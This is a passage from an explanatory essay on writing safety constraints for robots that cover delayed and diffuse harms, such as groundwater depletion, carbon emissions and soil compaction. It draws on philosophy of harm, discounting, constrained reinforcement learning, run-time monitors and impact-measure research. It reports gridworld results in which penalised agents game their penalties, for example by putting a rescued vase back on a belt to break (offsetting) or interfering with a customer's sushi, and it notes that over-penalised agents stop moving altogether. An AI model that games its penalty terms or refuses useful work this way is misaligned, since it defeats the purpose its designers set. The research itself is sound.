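Organised groups again offer the best case. The large project could ruin an irrigation co-operative that was founded in 1950 and owns the water rights. But the co-operative might also survive comfortably by selling its remaining water to a distant city while local people went short of it.

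Raz's approach to shared goods starts from the interests of individual people, so it doesn't solve the problem of comparing lives either. It fits better with a threshold for harm, since the people of 2150 will each have an interest in enough water even though nobody can compare their lives with ones they would otherwise have had.

The reply also fails when the community owes its existence to the project. Suppose the valley was empty in 2030 and the orchards attracted settlers, who built a town with its own festivals and dialect. The town wouldn't exist without the project, so it isn't worse off than it would have been. The non-identity problem therefore applies to the community as well as to the people. A similar problem could arise in an inhabited valley if newcomers changed the place so much that nobody could say whether the old community had survived.

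The appeal to a lasting community is therefore most convincing for an old, organised group that would have existed anyway. It does little to protect the new towns that large projects tend to create. A threshold would protect people in both cases, but only up to the minimum it sets.

### How much does a later harm count?

Even if a future harm counts, people disagree about how much. Economists often use *social discounting*, which gives costs and benefits less weight the later they occur. They choose a yearly rate and calculate:

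value today = future harm ÷ (1 + rate)^years

At a discount rate of 1%, a harm of 100 in 50 years has a present value of 100 ÷ 1.01^50, or about 61, compared with about 9 at a rate of 5%. The choice of rate matters even more over longer periods.

| Yearly rate | Harm of 100 in 10 years | In 50 years | In 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99 | 95 | 82 |
| 1% | 91 | 61 | 14 |
| 5% | 61 | 9 | Less than 0.01 |

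At 5%, a government comparing the two valley projects in 2030 would hardly notice the shortage of 2150. (Programmers use similar discount factors to train machines, but for partly different reasons.)

Some reasons for discounting are fairly uncontroversial when the harm is a sum of money. Money invested today can grow, so a smaller amount now may pay for a larger loss later. If future people are richer, losing $100 will probably hurt them less than it would hurt people today. The harm may also never happen.

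But these reasons don't always justify a steady rate. If the project leaves the valley's people poorer than their ancestors, each lost dollar will hurt them more, which is a reason to give their losses extra weight. Uncertainty also doesn't always grow with time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a prediction that some resource will have run out is more likely to be true of the distant future than the near future.

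The main philosophical dispute is about *pure time preference*, giving well-being less weight just because it comes later. Frank Ramsey, a British mathematician and philosopher, rejected this in 1928, and Parfit also argued against it. A broken leg will hurt as much in 2076 as it does now. If the whole 5% rate were pure time preference, preventing one death today would count for more than preventing eleven deaths 50 years from now.

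Defenders of pure time preference reply that people do care less about the distant future, and that governments should respect the preferences of the citizens they serve. They also worry that without it, people today might have to make huge sacrifices for the many generations to come. Economists have disagreed about what rate to use. In his 2006 review of climate change for the British government, Nicholas Stern used a pure time preference of 0.1% a year, to allow for the chance that humanity would die out. The American economist William Nordhaus used about 1.5%, arguing that the overall discount rate should match the returns people actually expect on their savings.

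The case against pure time preference seems stronger for a safety rule. People may choose to neglect their own future, but the residents of 2150 have no say in what happens to their water. Huge sacrifices are a real worry, but a threshold already limits them, since it requires people today only to leave enough for others, rather than to maximise well-being for all time.

A fixed limit on the groundwater would apply as strictly in 2150 as in 2030, so the robots would not need a discount rate, but whoever set the limit might still use one. A stricter limit would mean fewer almonds and lower incomes from the first year, and the government would have to decide how much of that loss to accept to save water for later residents.

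## How can a rule forbid harm to which each robot adds almost nothing?

A limit on groundwater determines when thousands of pumping robots must stop, but not how much each one may pump. A single pump lowers the water by too little to measure, so if each robot's rule forbids only the harm that robot does, all of them may keep pumping until the valley is dry.

Harm to which each robot adds almost nothing is a case of accumulative harm, which Feinberg discussed in *Harm to Others*, using air pollution as an example. The exhaust from a million cars can make people ill even though one car's exhaust makes nobody ill. Feinberg thought, broadly, that a polluter wrongs others by exceeding a fair share of the total, so somebody has to allocate the shares before anyone can exceed one.

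Parfit described a starker case, the "harmless torturers". A thousand torturers each press a button that slightly raises the electric current through each of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the effect of any one press, but together the presses leave every victim in severe pain. Each torturer can claim, apparently truthfully, that nobody would have felt any better if he had not pressed his button.

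### The chance of making the difference

Kagan (2011) argues in *Do I Make a Difference?* that people who excuse an act because it adds almost nothing to a harm usually overlook a small chance of doing great damage. Suppose a butcher orders a new crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most purchases have no effect on how many chickens farmers raise, but every 25th triggers a new order. A customer who doesn't know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of adding 25 chickens, so each purchase adds one chicken on average.

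Kagan's general formula, slightly rearranged, is:

expected value of one act = (g − B) ÷ n

Here *n* is the number of acts, *B* is the damage that one of them triggers, and *g* is the total good they do. Kagan assumes that each act contributes equally to *g*. If the acts together do more harm than good, *B* is larger than *g* and each act has a negative expected value. The same reasoning would apply to fishing robots on a small lake. Catching one more fish usually makes no difference, but at some unknown point it causes the population to crash.

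The formula works only if some act triggers the damage, and it isn't obvious that the torturers' case contains such an act. Kagan thinks all such cases do. Julia Nefsky, who calls them collective harm cases, disputes this in a reply. Sometimes there may be no precise fact about where the harm begins, so no single act has a chance of triggering it. Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, also denies that every case involves a trigger. Delivery drones over a town might be an example of a case without one. Two hundred can make a garden unpleasant to sit in, but perhaps no particular drone makes the hum intolerable.

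In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, Budolfson (2018) accepts for the sake of argument that there is always a trigger, but denies that the chance of reaching it is 1 in *n*. He imagines a man named Richard who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If Richard ever sells more than 18,000, he will print 25,000 the next month. For each purchase to add one shirt on average, it would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering those 5,000 extra shirts. But sales never come near 18,000, so the real chance is close to zero. Budolfson thinks real supply chains contain similar buffers, such as meat that shops expect to throw away.

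Budolfson makes the same point about electricity. Turning off the lights in one house changes the local voltage very slightly, but the power company can't detect the change, so he puts the expected effect on power generation near zero. On his view, the same would be true of charging one robot. An engineer might reply that the robot's energy has to come from somewhere, and that power stations meet the total demand from many loads that are each too small to detect.

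Budolfson's objection has less force against a rule for robots than against a moral demand on shoppers. A shopper chooses only for herself, while a manufacturer that writes one charging rule for 10,000 robots makes a single decision with a measurable effect. Some robots also do damage directly, such as a diesel robot that emits carbon dioxide as it works, with no supply chain to absorb the difference. Still, he is right that calculating an expected harm requires estimating what an additional act does, not just counting the participants.

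### One death per 4,434 tonnes

Bressler (2021), in *The mortality cost of carbon*, made such an estimate for carbon dioxide. He added the effect of temperature on death rates to DICE, a computer model that links the economy and the climate, and estimated how many additional deaths one extra tonne emitted in 2020 would cause by 2100. His central estimate is 0.000226 deaths, or one death for every 4,434 tonnes.

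Suppose a company runs 10,000 diesel farm robots for five years, and each emits half a tonne of CO2 a year. The fleet emits 10,000 × 0.5 × 5 = 25,000 tonnes. At one expected death per 4,434 tonnes, that is about 5.6 expected deaths. Each robot accounts for about 0.00056 of a death, which is like a 1 in 1,800 chance of killing someone during its working life.

These figures are very uncertain. They depend on which studies of heat and mortality Bressler uses and on how hot the world gets, because in his model each additional bit of warming kills more people than the last. The table applies his estimates to the invented fleet.

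| Warming by 2100 | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 °C | 4.3 fewer deaths | 5.6 deaths | 17 deaths |
| 2.4 °C | 5.4 fewer deaths | 2.7 deaths | 13 deaths |

The low estimates imply that extra emissions save lives, presumably because fewer people die of cold. All the figures leave out deaths not caused by temperature, such as those in floods. They also apply to emissions in 2020, so they are only a rough guide to robots working today.

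Later work gives Bressler's figure mixed support. In 2023 Joshua Pearce and Richard Parncutt compared several estimates and proposed an order-of-magnitude rule of one death per 1,000 tonnes of fossil carbon (about 3,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide). Tamma Carleton and colleagues published a lower estimate in 2022, allowing for how people adapt to heat. They valued the deaths from a tonne of carbon dioxide at about $37 under high emissions, whereas including deaths adds $221 to the cost of a tonne in Bressler's model. The two estimates value lives differently, so the gap in deaths may be smaller than the gap in dollars.

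A simpler calculation would divide all the deaths from climate change among emitters in proportion to their emissions. Gesang, in *Utilitarianism and Heuristics*, objects that this isn't an expected-utility analysis, because it ignores how probable the effects are. Bressler's method avoids part of this problem by comparing the world with and without the extra emissions. But his model treats deaths as a smooth curve, which assumes that even a small addition of emissions does proportionate damage.

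Measuring a diffuse effect in expected deaths makes it look much more like the harm that injury rules already cover. The victims are people who die earlier than they otherwise would have, so nobody needs to decide whether the climate or a community can be a victim. Their deaths fit even the narrow definition of harm in ISO 12100. But nobody can say who these people are or which robot was responsible, and many of them haven't been born. Of the 226 deaths that Bressler attributes to a million tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 40 fall in the last five years of the century and only five between 2046 and 2050.

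### The computers in self-driving cars

Self-driving cars could do this kind of damage on a large scale. Sudhakar, Sze and Karaman (2022), in *Data Centers on Wheels*, estimated the emissions from the computers that steer the cars, leaving out the motors. They multiplied five things together:

yearly emissions = cars × computer power × hours driven per day × 365 × emissions per unit of electricity

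A car's onboard computer that uses 0.84 kilowatts for an hour a day consumes about 307 kilowatt-hours a year. With electricity of average carbon intensity, that causes about 0.14 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. A billion such computers would cause 140 million tonnes a year, as much as all the world's data centres did in 2018.

At Bressler's central rate, one car's computer would cause about 0.00003 expected deaths for each year of driving, a risk safety engineers would not normally notice. The billion cars together would cause about 32,000, or 15,000 if warming stays at 2.4 °C.

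The billion self-driving cars are hypothetical, and their emissions would depend on how quickly their computers become more efficient. Sudhakar and colleagues found that this efficiency was doubling about every 2.8 years. In one of their scenarios, nearly all cars are self-driving by 2050, their computing workload doubles every three years, and electricity becomes cleaner only at its 2019 pace. Efficiency would then have to double every 1.1 years to keep emissions at the level of the 2018 data centres. The full footprint would be larger, because these totals exclude the cars' sensors and the manufacture of the computers.

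### When every movement is forbidden

A robot couldn't obey a rule that forbids any action causing even a tiny fraction of an expected death. Suppose a delivery robot is carrying insulin across town. Moving uses electricity, which adds slightly to the expected deaths from climate change, so the robot must stand still. If the rule also has an inaction clause like the one in Asimov's First Law, the robot mustn't stand still either, because the patient may die without the insulin. Lexical priority makes matters worse, since even a one-in-a-billion chance of a death would outweigh any human order.

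*The paralysis argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion about people, based on effects nobody can foresee. Suppose a woman drives to the supermarket for milk. She slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few milliseconds can change which child is born. That child may grow up to cause a fatal car crash or save someone's life, and will in turn affect who else is born. Over the centuries, her trip may cause thousands of deaths and prevent thousands of others, and she has no reason to expect more of one than the other.

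If only the total outcome matters, the unforeseeable deaths and rescues cancel out on average. But many philosophers think the reasons against harming people are stronger than the reasons for helping them. Suppose harm counts twice as much as benefit, and the trip will save 1,000 lives and end 1,000. The balance is 1,000 − 2 × 1,000 = −1,000, and the benefit of a carton of milk is too small to offset that. The balance is negative whenever harm counts for more than benefit.

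These philosophers also usually think it is worse to do harm than to allow it. If the woman stays at home, people will still die in crashes, but she will only have allowed their deaths. So she should apparently do as little as possible for the rest of her life. MacAskill and Mogensen find this absurd, and conclude that something in the usual view of harm has to change.

A robot could have the same problem. It might never move if engineers used Richens and colleagues' penalty for harm, counted every distant effect and treated standing still as the default.

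### Ways out of paralysis

One reply is to ignore consequences that nobody could foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that "foreseeable" is hard to define. If a rule ignored any outcome with a probability below one in a million, a robot could press a button with a slightly smaller chance of killing one person, but also a button with that same chance of killing a million people. The acceptable probability has to fall as the possible harm grows, which means going back to something like expected harm.

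Another reply appeals to the *doctrine of double effect*, which treats intended harm as worse than harm that is only a side effect. Richard Yetter Chappell's blog post *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) credits David O'Brien with the suggestion. The woman buying milk doesn't intend anyone's death, so a strict ban on intended harm wouldn't keep her at home. Side effects could still make an act wrong, but only if they outweighed its expected benefits. Chappell adds that Howard Nye argued against this solution in 2014, partly by comparing small intended harms with much greater side effects.

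The doctrine of double effect would be of little use in an extended rule. Nobody builds a robot to warm the climate or compact the soil, so nearly all the damage the rule is supposed to limit would be a side effect. A strict ban on intended harm would not cover it, and the engineers would still have to decide how to weigh it.

*The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (Unruh, 2023) suggests that doing harm is no worse than allowing it if, as far as anyone can tell beforehand, the behaviour doesn't raise anyone's risk of harm. Nobody can tell whether a trip to the supermarket makes any particular person more or less likely to die in a crash in 2150, so the special objection to doing harm doesn't apply. Burning diesel is different because it predictably raises the risk for people who live in hot places. A rule based on this proposal could therefore let a robot ignore the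 unknowable effects of its movements on future births but still require it to limit its emissions.

But MacAskill and Mogensen describe a case that seems to be a problem for Unruh's test. A town considers buying an ambulance with an on-board AI. If the ambulance is carrying several patients and someone is in its way, the AI will run that person over when stopping would lead to more deaths. Every resident is equally likely to walk on the town's roads and equally likely to need medical help. Since the AI kills only when that saves a greater number, buying the ambulance could lower everyone's risk of dying. MacAskill and Mogensen still think it would be wrong for the town to use it. If they are right, a rule based only on risk judged beforehand would permit too much. Engineers could avoid this by keeping an ordinary injury rule for people near the machine and using Unruh's test only for distant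 and diffuse effects.

Dropping the inaction clause would also free the insulin robot from having to move and stand still at once. But it would bring back the problem in "Little Lost Robot", where a robot could drop a weight that it is able to catch and then not catch it. Philosophers call this "letting oneself do harm". Unruh argues in *Letting Climate Change* that climate change has a similar structure, and that such cases are best seen as an unusual way of allowing harm, in which the agent's own part still matters. This suggests a middle course for robots between a general duty to rescue and no duty at all. A robot would have to stop or repair damage it had started, such as a leak from its own fuel tank, but not other leaks in the valley.

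MacAskill and Mogensen instead prefer to accept that people should devote their lives to improving the distant future. An act with that aim has enormous possible benefits to weigh against its unforeseeable harms. They admit that this is extraordinarily demanding. It would also be an unsuitable requirement for a robot bought for a narrow task, such as mowing a lawn.

### A limit for each robot

The simplest workable rule sets a tolerable amount of risk for each robot. Suppose engineers allow each robot to cause no more than 0.001 expected deaths over its working life. The diesel farm robots, at 0.00056 each, would be allowed to operate, and so would the robot carrying insulin.

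The limit doesn't cap the number of robots, though. With 10,000 farm robots the total is 5.6 expected deaths, but with ten million it is about 5,600, even though every robot obeys the rule. A manufacturer whose large robot exceeded the limit could also replace it with ten small ones that together did the same damage.

Limiting the risk to each possible victim wouldn't help. If the 5.6 expected deaths are spread evenly over eight billion people, the fleet adds less than one chance in a billion to anyone's risk of dying. Regulators tolerate far greater risks from factories and railways. Dividing the harm among many robots or many people makes each share look negligible, but the expected number of deaths is still 5.6.

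The estimates for self-driving cars show how quickly a fixed limit can become too loose. The middle column of this table shows the total emissions if each computer may use 0.84 kilowatts. The last column shows the power each computer could use if the total had to stay at 140 million tonnes a year.

| Cars driving an hour a day | Total at 0.84 kW each | Power allowed for a fixed total |
|---|---|---|
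| 100 million | 14 million tonnes | 8.4 kW |
| 1 billion | 140 million tonnes | 0.84 kW |
| 2 billion | 280 million tonnes | 0.42 kW |
| 3 billion | 420 million tonnes | 0.28 kW |

Sudhakar and colleagues cite projections of 1.8 to 3 billion vehicles in 2050. A per-vehicle limit that was right for one billion vehicles could therefore be three times too high within the lifetime of a standard.

### A share of a fixed total

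The alternative is to limit the total harm and give each robot a share, as Feinberg's account of pollution suggests. This solves the problem of growth, because each share shrinks when the fleet expands. The rule is still a constraint, because no robot may exceed its share.

But a robot can't work out its share from its own sensors. Somebody has to tell it how much total damage is acceptable, how much of that robots may cause, and how many other robots there are, including competitors' robots. These numbers need regular updates, and a robot that loses its connection needs a safe figure to use in the meantime. An old car might be unable to meet its new limit. If its computer needs 0.84 kilowatts to drive safely and its allowance is cut to 0.28, the car would have to drive less, because saving power by watching for fewer pedestrians would make it much more dangerous.

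The unit used to divide emissions into shares also matters. Sudhakar and colleagues note that a billion private cars driving one hour a day would cause the same computing emissions as 100 million shared cars driving ten hours a day. Equal shares per car would forbid the shared cars to drive more than an hour a day, even though building fewer cars would reduce manufacturing emissions. Shares per hour of driving, or per passenger carried, would avoid this, but would raise the question of whether an hour of carrying insulin deserves a larger share than an hour of mowing.

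A cap is easiest to justify where the damage has a threshold. On Kagan's lake, biologists could estimate how many fish the population can lose without crashing and divide that number among the boats. The climate has no equally clear limit, although Bressler's model gives some reason to pick one. In the model, yearly deaths stay at around 100,000 below 2 °C of warming, then climb to more than four million at 4 °C. Choosing a limit means deciding how many deaths to accept, and a robot's manufacturer has no obvious authority to do that.

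### A charge for each unit of damage

A charge works without counting robots. The owner pays for every tonne, or the software subtracts the cost from the task's value when deciding whether to do it. A robot carrying insulin would still go, while one collecting a forgotten umbrella might wait until it could combine the trip with another delivery.

The price is hard to choose. The version of DICE that Bressler started from put the damage from a tonne emitted in 2020 at $37, and including deaths from heat and cold raised this to $258. At the lower price, the farm company would pay $925,000 for its 25,000 tonnes, or about $93 per robot over five years. At the higher price, it would pay $6.45 million, or $645 per robot. With those deaths included, Bressler's central estimates rise from $135 to $789 a tonne as the value placed on a year of life rises from one year's average consumption to sixteen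 times as much. Unlike his count of deaths, these prices also depend on a discount rate.

A charge isn't a constraint, because an owner who can afford it may do unlimited damage. That may be acceptable for carbon dioxide, where each extra tonne does roughly as much harm as the one before. It would be dangerous on the lake, where a rich fishing company could pay for every fish it took and still push the population past the point at which it crashes.

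Governments can combine a cap with a price by issuing a limited number of permits and letting companies trade them. The European Union does this for power stations. If its cap holds, a robot that uses less electricity may not reduce total emissions by much, because the power station can sell its spare permits to another polluter. A limit built into each robot is likely to achieve more where no wider cap exists, such as when forty farmers' robots all take water from the same river.

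## How can harm that appears years later be written as a constraint?

A limit on how much river water a robot takes is fairly easy to write because a flow meter shows the amount immediately, but a limit on damage that nobody will see for ten years is much harder. Computer scientists have developed several ways to make machines avoid unwanted effects, but they designed nearly all of them for effects that appear within seconds or minutes.

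### A First Law for software

In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) tried to turn Asimov's First Law into something a program could check. They worked on planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. Their examples include a robot that fills a pothole as ordered but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway, and a program that frees disk space by deleting irreplaceable files.

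"The First Law of Robotics (A Call to Arms)" (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) proposes two kinds of condition. A "dont-disturb" condition forbids a robot to make a certain statement false if it was true when the order arrived. A "restore" condition lets the robot make the statement false while it works, but the robot should make it true again before it finishes. For example, a digging robot might be forbidden to cut a buried cable but allowed to open a farm gate if it shuts the gate afterwards. A "dont-disturb" condition always overrides the user's order, which always overrides a "restore" condition.

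The planner checks each action before adding it to the plan. Suppose it has been ordered to free up storage space and is considering deleting a research paper, but a condition protects every file that has no backup. It can add a step that copies the paper to tape first, or look for another way to free the space. If neither works, it must refuse the order.

This is a true constraint, because no order is urgent enough to override it. But Weld and Etzioni assumed that the robot starts with complete and correct information about the world, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has certain effects. All these assumptions usually fail for delayed harm. For example, how much a new ditch dries out a marsh depends on next summer's rain and on how much water the neighbours pump. The planner also stops checking when the plan ends, so a robot could leave a vase on the edge of a shelf,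 where it might later fall, and still satisfy the constraint.

The conditions also protect only what is still intact. Weld and Etzioni explain that a rule to keep somebody's files private doesn't cover a file that anyone could already read. By the same logic, a robot that must not let a marsh fall below a certain water level may keep draining it if a dry year has already taken it below that level. Each new order also starts a new comparison, much like the repeated surveys that let the meadow's baseline slip.

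Weld and Etzioni called their paper a "call to arms" and listed its assumption of a static, fully known world among the problems still to solve. They also worried that a robot with a duty like Asimov's inaction clause might spend all its time looking for danger.

### A budget for harm

Engineers now often treat safety as a *constrained decision problem*. The robot acts in steps, and after each step it receives a reward for progress on its task and a cost for any harm. The engineers then look for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that does the following:

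maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

Here *d* is the budget for harm. An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two policies under a budget of 8. One has a reward of 90 and a harm of 12, and the other has a reward of 70 and a harm of 5. A program that only maximised reward would choose the first policy, but the constraint allows only the second, and would do so even if the first policy's reward were 9,000.

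In principle, a cumulative limit counts harm no matter when it occurs. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) recommends cumulative limits partly for this reason. However, that survey is about delays caused by slow communications and motors, such as when self-driving trucks in a convoy react late to one another. Delays of years raise further problems, starting with how reinforcement learning programs add up harm.

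### Ten minutes is a long time

Most programs of this kind use a *discount factor*, a number slightly below one that reduces the weight of each later step. It keeps the total finite when a task has no fixed end, and it usually makes learning easier. The weight of a cost after *t* steps is:

weight = (discount factor)^t

Suppose a robot takes one step per second and its discount factor is 0.99. A harm one minute away keeps 0.99^60, or about 55%, of its weight. A harm ten minutes away keeps about 0.2%, and one an hour away keeps less than a trillionth of 1%. By comparison, an economist who discounts at 5% a year gives a harm ten years away 61% of its weight. The engineer may have chosen 0.99 because the robot learned well with it, without meaning to express any view about the future.

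A discount factor closer to one would help, but it would have to be about 0.99999998 to preserve half the weight of a cost one year away. Learning then becomes much harder. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a mathematical guarantee for programs that learn to limit counterfactual harm, but the guarantee weakens as 1 ÷ (1 − discount factor) grows. That number is 100 for a discount factor of 0.99 and about 45 million for 0.99999998.

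Engineers could also make each time step last a season instead of a second, or discount the rewards but not the harm. The simplest solution may be to count later harm toward the robot's limit as soon as it acts. For example, each pass over wet soil could immediately add three units of harm because agronomists expect the compaction to reduce harvests for years. The discount factor then hardly matters, but the constraint depends on the accuracy of the agronomists' forecast.

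### Late signals, many causes and poor forecasts

Even with the right weights, a robot can't keep within a harm budget if it has no measure of how much it has used. A harvester that compacts wet soil receives no sign of damage that day. If its cost signal depends on harvests several years later, its running total stays at zero while it compacts the soil.

A penalty for delayed harm can also lose its effect. *Regret-Aware Policy Optimization* (Hiremath, 2026) studies systems that recommend online content, where harm may appear well after people have seen an item. Safety methods often add a penalty when harm appears and let the penalty fade when no more harm follows. If the same item then returns in the same circumstances, the system may spread it again.

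Hiremath simulated this on networks of connected points. In those with 250 points, a repeated item reached 98% of its original peak spread even when the program had a record of past harm. The peak fell to 33% when the platform itself used the record to steer items away from places they had harmed, and the program still earned 82% of its usual reward. When Hiremath switched off the steering for the repeat, the peak rose to 91%.

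A company could do something similar with farm robots by keeping a permanent map of damaged fields and sending the machines elsewhere, but the first field would still be damaged. The simulation also used a known delay and gave the system the location of the harm, and real farmers may not have this information.

Working out which action caused the harm is a separate problem. *TraCeS* (2025) examines how a program can estimate each step's contribution when people have labelled only whole runs as safe or unsafe. This can work when there are many short runs to compare. But if a harvester crosses a field 40 times a year and the soil is compacted after ten years, the engineers have only one label for 400 passes, and the farmer's tractor and several wet winters may also have contributed.

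Engineers might instead predict the damage with a computer model, but small errors can build up. If a model overestimates a quantity by 1% each month and every error carries into the next month, its estimate after ten years is 1.01^120, or about 3.3, times the true figure. Real errors may partly cancel out, but the model might also leave out possible changes, such as the farmer switching crops or the government building a dam.

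### When does the violation happen?

A hard constraint needs an identifiable moment at which the robot breaks it. *HASARD* (2025), a set of simulated tasks for testing safe behaviour, includes versions with hard constraints. In one, the run ends as soon as the player touches lava. But when a harvester ruins soil over many passes, or a village gradually loses its songs, nobody can identify the moment the harm occurred.

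A *run-time monitor* is a program that tracks a robot as it works and raises an alarm or stops it if it breaks a rule. The monitor has a record only of what has happened so far. In 1985 the computer scientists Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider formally defined two kinds of property that explain what such a monitor can detect. A *safety property* means that something bad never happens, and any violation appears at a definite point in the record. A *liveness property* means that something good eventually happens. No record can prove that a robot has violated a liveness property, because the good thing might still happen later.

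| Rule | What a monitor can establish |
|---|---|
| Wheel pressure never exceeds 100 kilopascals | A violation, immediately |
| The marsh refills within three years | A violation, but only after three years |
| The marsh eventually refills | Success if it refills, but never a violation |
| Whenever the marsh dries out, it eventually refills | Neither success nor a violation |
| The marsh holds as much water as it would have without the robot | Nothing without a forecast or a similar marsh to compare |

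A drafter can make a vague promise checkable by adding a deadline, as in the second row, but a violation may be detected too late to save the marsh. A limit on something measurable at the machine, such as wheel pressure, gives a much earlier warning.

### Penalising change instead of harm

An *impact measure* subtracts a penalty from the robot's reward according to how much the robot changes its surroundings, so no one has to list every harm in advance. The research agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) described avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding harm to other people. The approach looks promising for an extended rule, since a robot might leave a marsh or a village alone even if no one had defined what would harm it.

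Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the robot's score for each step as:

score = task reward − β × deviation from the baseline

The number β sets the size of the penalty for making a change. It should be high enough that the robot walks around a vase instead of breaking it to save a few seconds, but low enough that the robot will still break eggs to make an omelette.

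Researchers tested three baselines in gridworlds, which are tiny simulated worlds made of squares. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer while the robot walks to a goal nearby. With the *starting-state baseline*, the robot is penalized for irreversible changes from the state in which it began. Eating the sushi is such a change, so the robot takes the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it. A robot with no penalty left the sushi alone most of the time, so the penalty caused the interference. A robot with the starting-state baseline might similarly try to stop villagers from giving up an old custom.

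The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the robot has no reason to interfere. But this baseline fails in another gridworld, where the robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the robot had done nothing, the vase would be broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The robot therefore rescues the vase, collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt to break, which researchers call *offsetting*.

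The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing instead of its latest action. Once the vase is safely off the belt, doing nothing leaves it off, so the robot has no reason to put it back.

### Measuring the size of a change

The robot also needs to measure how far the world is from the baseline. A simple measure is how hard it would be to return to the baseline. But this measure gives every irreversible change the maximum penalty, so breaking one vase counts as much as breaking a hundred.

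*Relative reachability* counts how many possible states of the world the robot can no longer reach. Krakovna and colleagues define it as:

deviation = average over all states of max(0, reachability from the baseline − reachability from the present)

Suppose a robot could reach ten states before it moved a box (the numbers are invented). If it pushes the box into a corner, it can no longer reach four of them, so the deviation is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4. If it pushes the box along a wall and can still reach nine, the deviation is 0.1. The simpler measure would give both moves a score of 1.

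*Attainable utility* replaces the states with a set of other goals the robot might have had. It measures how much the robot's actions change its ability to achieve each goal, then averages the changes. An action that makes many of these goals unachievable gets a large penalty, even if none of them is the robot's current task.

The learning program ran through each gridworld 10,000 times, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 repetitions. The table shows the results for relative reachability when states that took longer to reach counted for less.

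| Baseline | Customer's sushi | Rescued vase | Box near a corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Robot takes it away | Stays safe | Robot avoids the corner |
| Inaction | Robot leaves it alone | Robot puts it back to break | Robot avoids the corner |
| Stepwise inaction | Robot leaves it alone | Stays safe | Robot avoids the corner |

Attainable utility also passed all three tests with the stepwise baseline. The simple measure of whether the program could get back to the baseline failed the box test with every baseline. These results are proofs of concept, because the worlds had only a few squares and the program had a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing.

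### The vase that breaks later

The stepwise baseline succeeded in these tests but has a serious weakness with delayed harm. Suppose a robot puts a vase on the conveyor belt. The vase is still intact after that step, so nothing seems wrong. By the time it falls, the robot's latest action is not the cause, so the broken vase appears in the baseline too.

Researchers deal with delayed harm by simulating two futures after each action, one in which the robot took the action and one in which it did nothing. In both, the robot then stays idle. If a vase breaks in only one future, the robot receives a penalty immediately. But Krakovna and colleagues used a discount factor to give later differences less weight. With a discount factor of 0.99 per second, a vase that breaks after ten minutes adds about 0.2% of the penalty for one that breaks at once. Other researchers compared the two futures at a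 single later time, which misses anything that happens after it.

Even with a good simulation, a robot can have no reason to prevent harm it has set in motion, as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) showed in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. In their example, a robot on its way to the shops opens the front door, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase and break it. The robot receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is the expected outcome of doing nothing, so the robot gains nothing by closing the door. In a marsh, a robot might likewise receive the penalty for digging a ditch and then have no reason to fill it in.

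They therefore recommended the inaction baseline from the start of the task, which gives the robot a reason to close the door. But the same baseline led the other robot to put the vase back on the belt. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, concluded that neither baseline is satisfactory. A robot should undo the side effects of its work without undoing the work's purpose, and they found no existing baseline that reliably distinguishes the two.

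For harm that takes years to appear, the inaction baseline seems the best of the three because it still counts earlier damage and leaves out changes the robot didn't cause. But it requires a forecast of how the place would have developed without the robot, the same difficulty ecologists face with the meadow.

Doing nothing isn't always a safe comparison either. If a self-driving car stopped steering on a motorway, it would crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that spilling coffee in the car doesn't count as a side effect when compared with a crash. In a chaotic environment, even an ordinary movement may eventually change the weather, and Lindner and colleagues warn that a robot able to predict such changes in detail might refuse to move. They suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two exact futures, but as far as they knew, nobody had yet put this into practice.

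### Tests in larger worlds

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested attainable utility in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. Coloured cells live, die and spread according to simple rules, and the player earns points for creating or removing certain cells, but none for green cells. The side-effect score measures how much the green cells at the end differ from how they would have been if the game had run by itself.

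| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Remove cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

The penalty reduced side effects in every task, but by very different amounts. A cruder penalty for any change from the starting state did even better in two of the calmer tasks, but in the random one it usually left the player wandering without earning anything. The results also depended on the size of the penalty. When Turner and colleagues raised it far enough, the player stopped moving altogether.

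Lindner and colleagues explain that setting a penalty for harm is closely related to setting a constraint, because a suitable penalty can produce the same behaviour as a fixed limit. The usual way to find it is to start high and lower the penalty until the robot does useful work. They warn that the robot may go straight from doing nothing to doing damage, with no safe setting tried in between. That may be acceptable in a game that engineers can restart, but a farmer would not learn for years that the penalty was too low.

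More recent work has not removed these limits. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that impact measures still work only in fairly simple settings such as gridworlds, partly because the machine has to observe the full state of its surroundings. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline, which has known problems with delayed harm.

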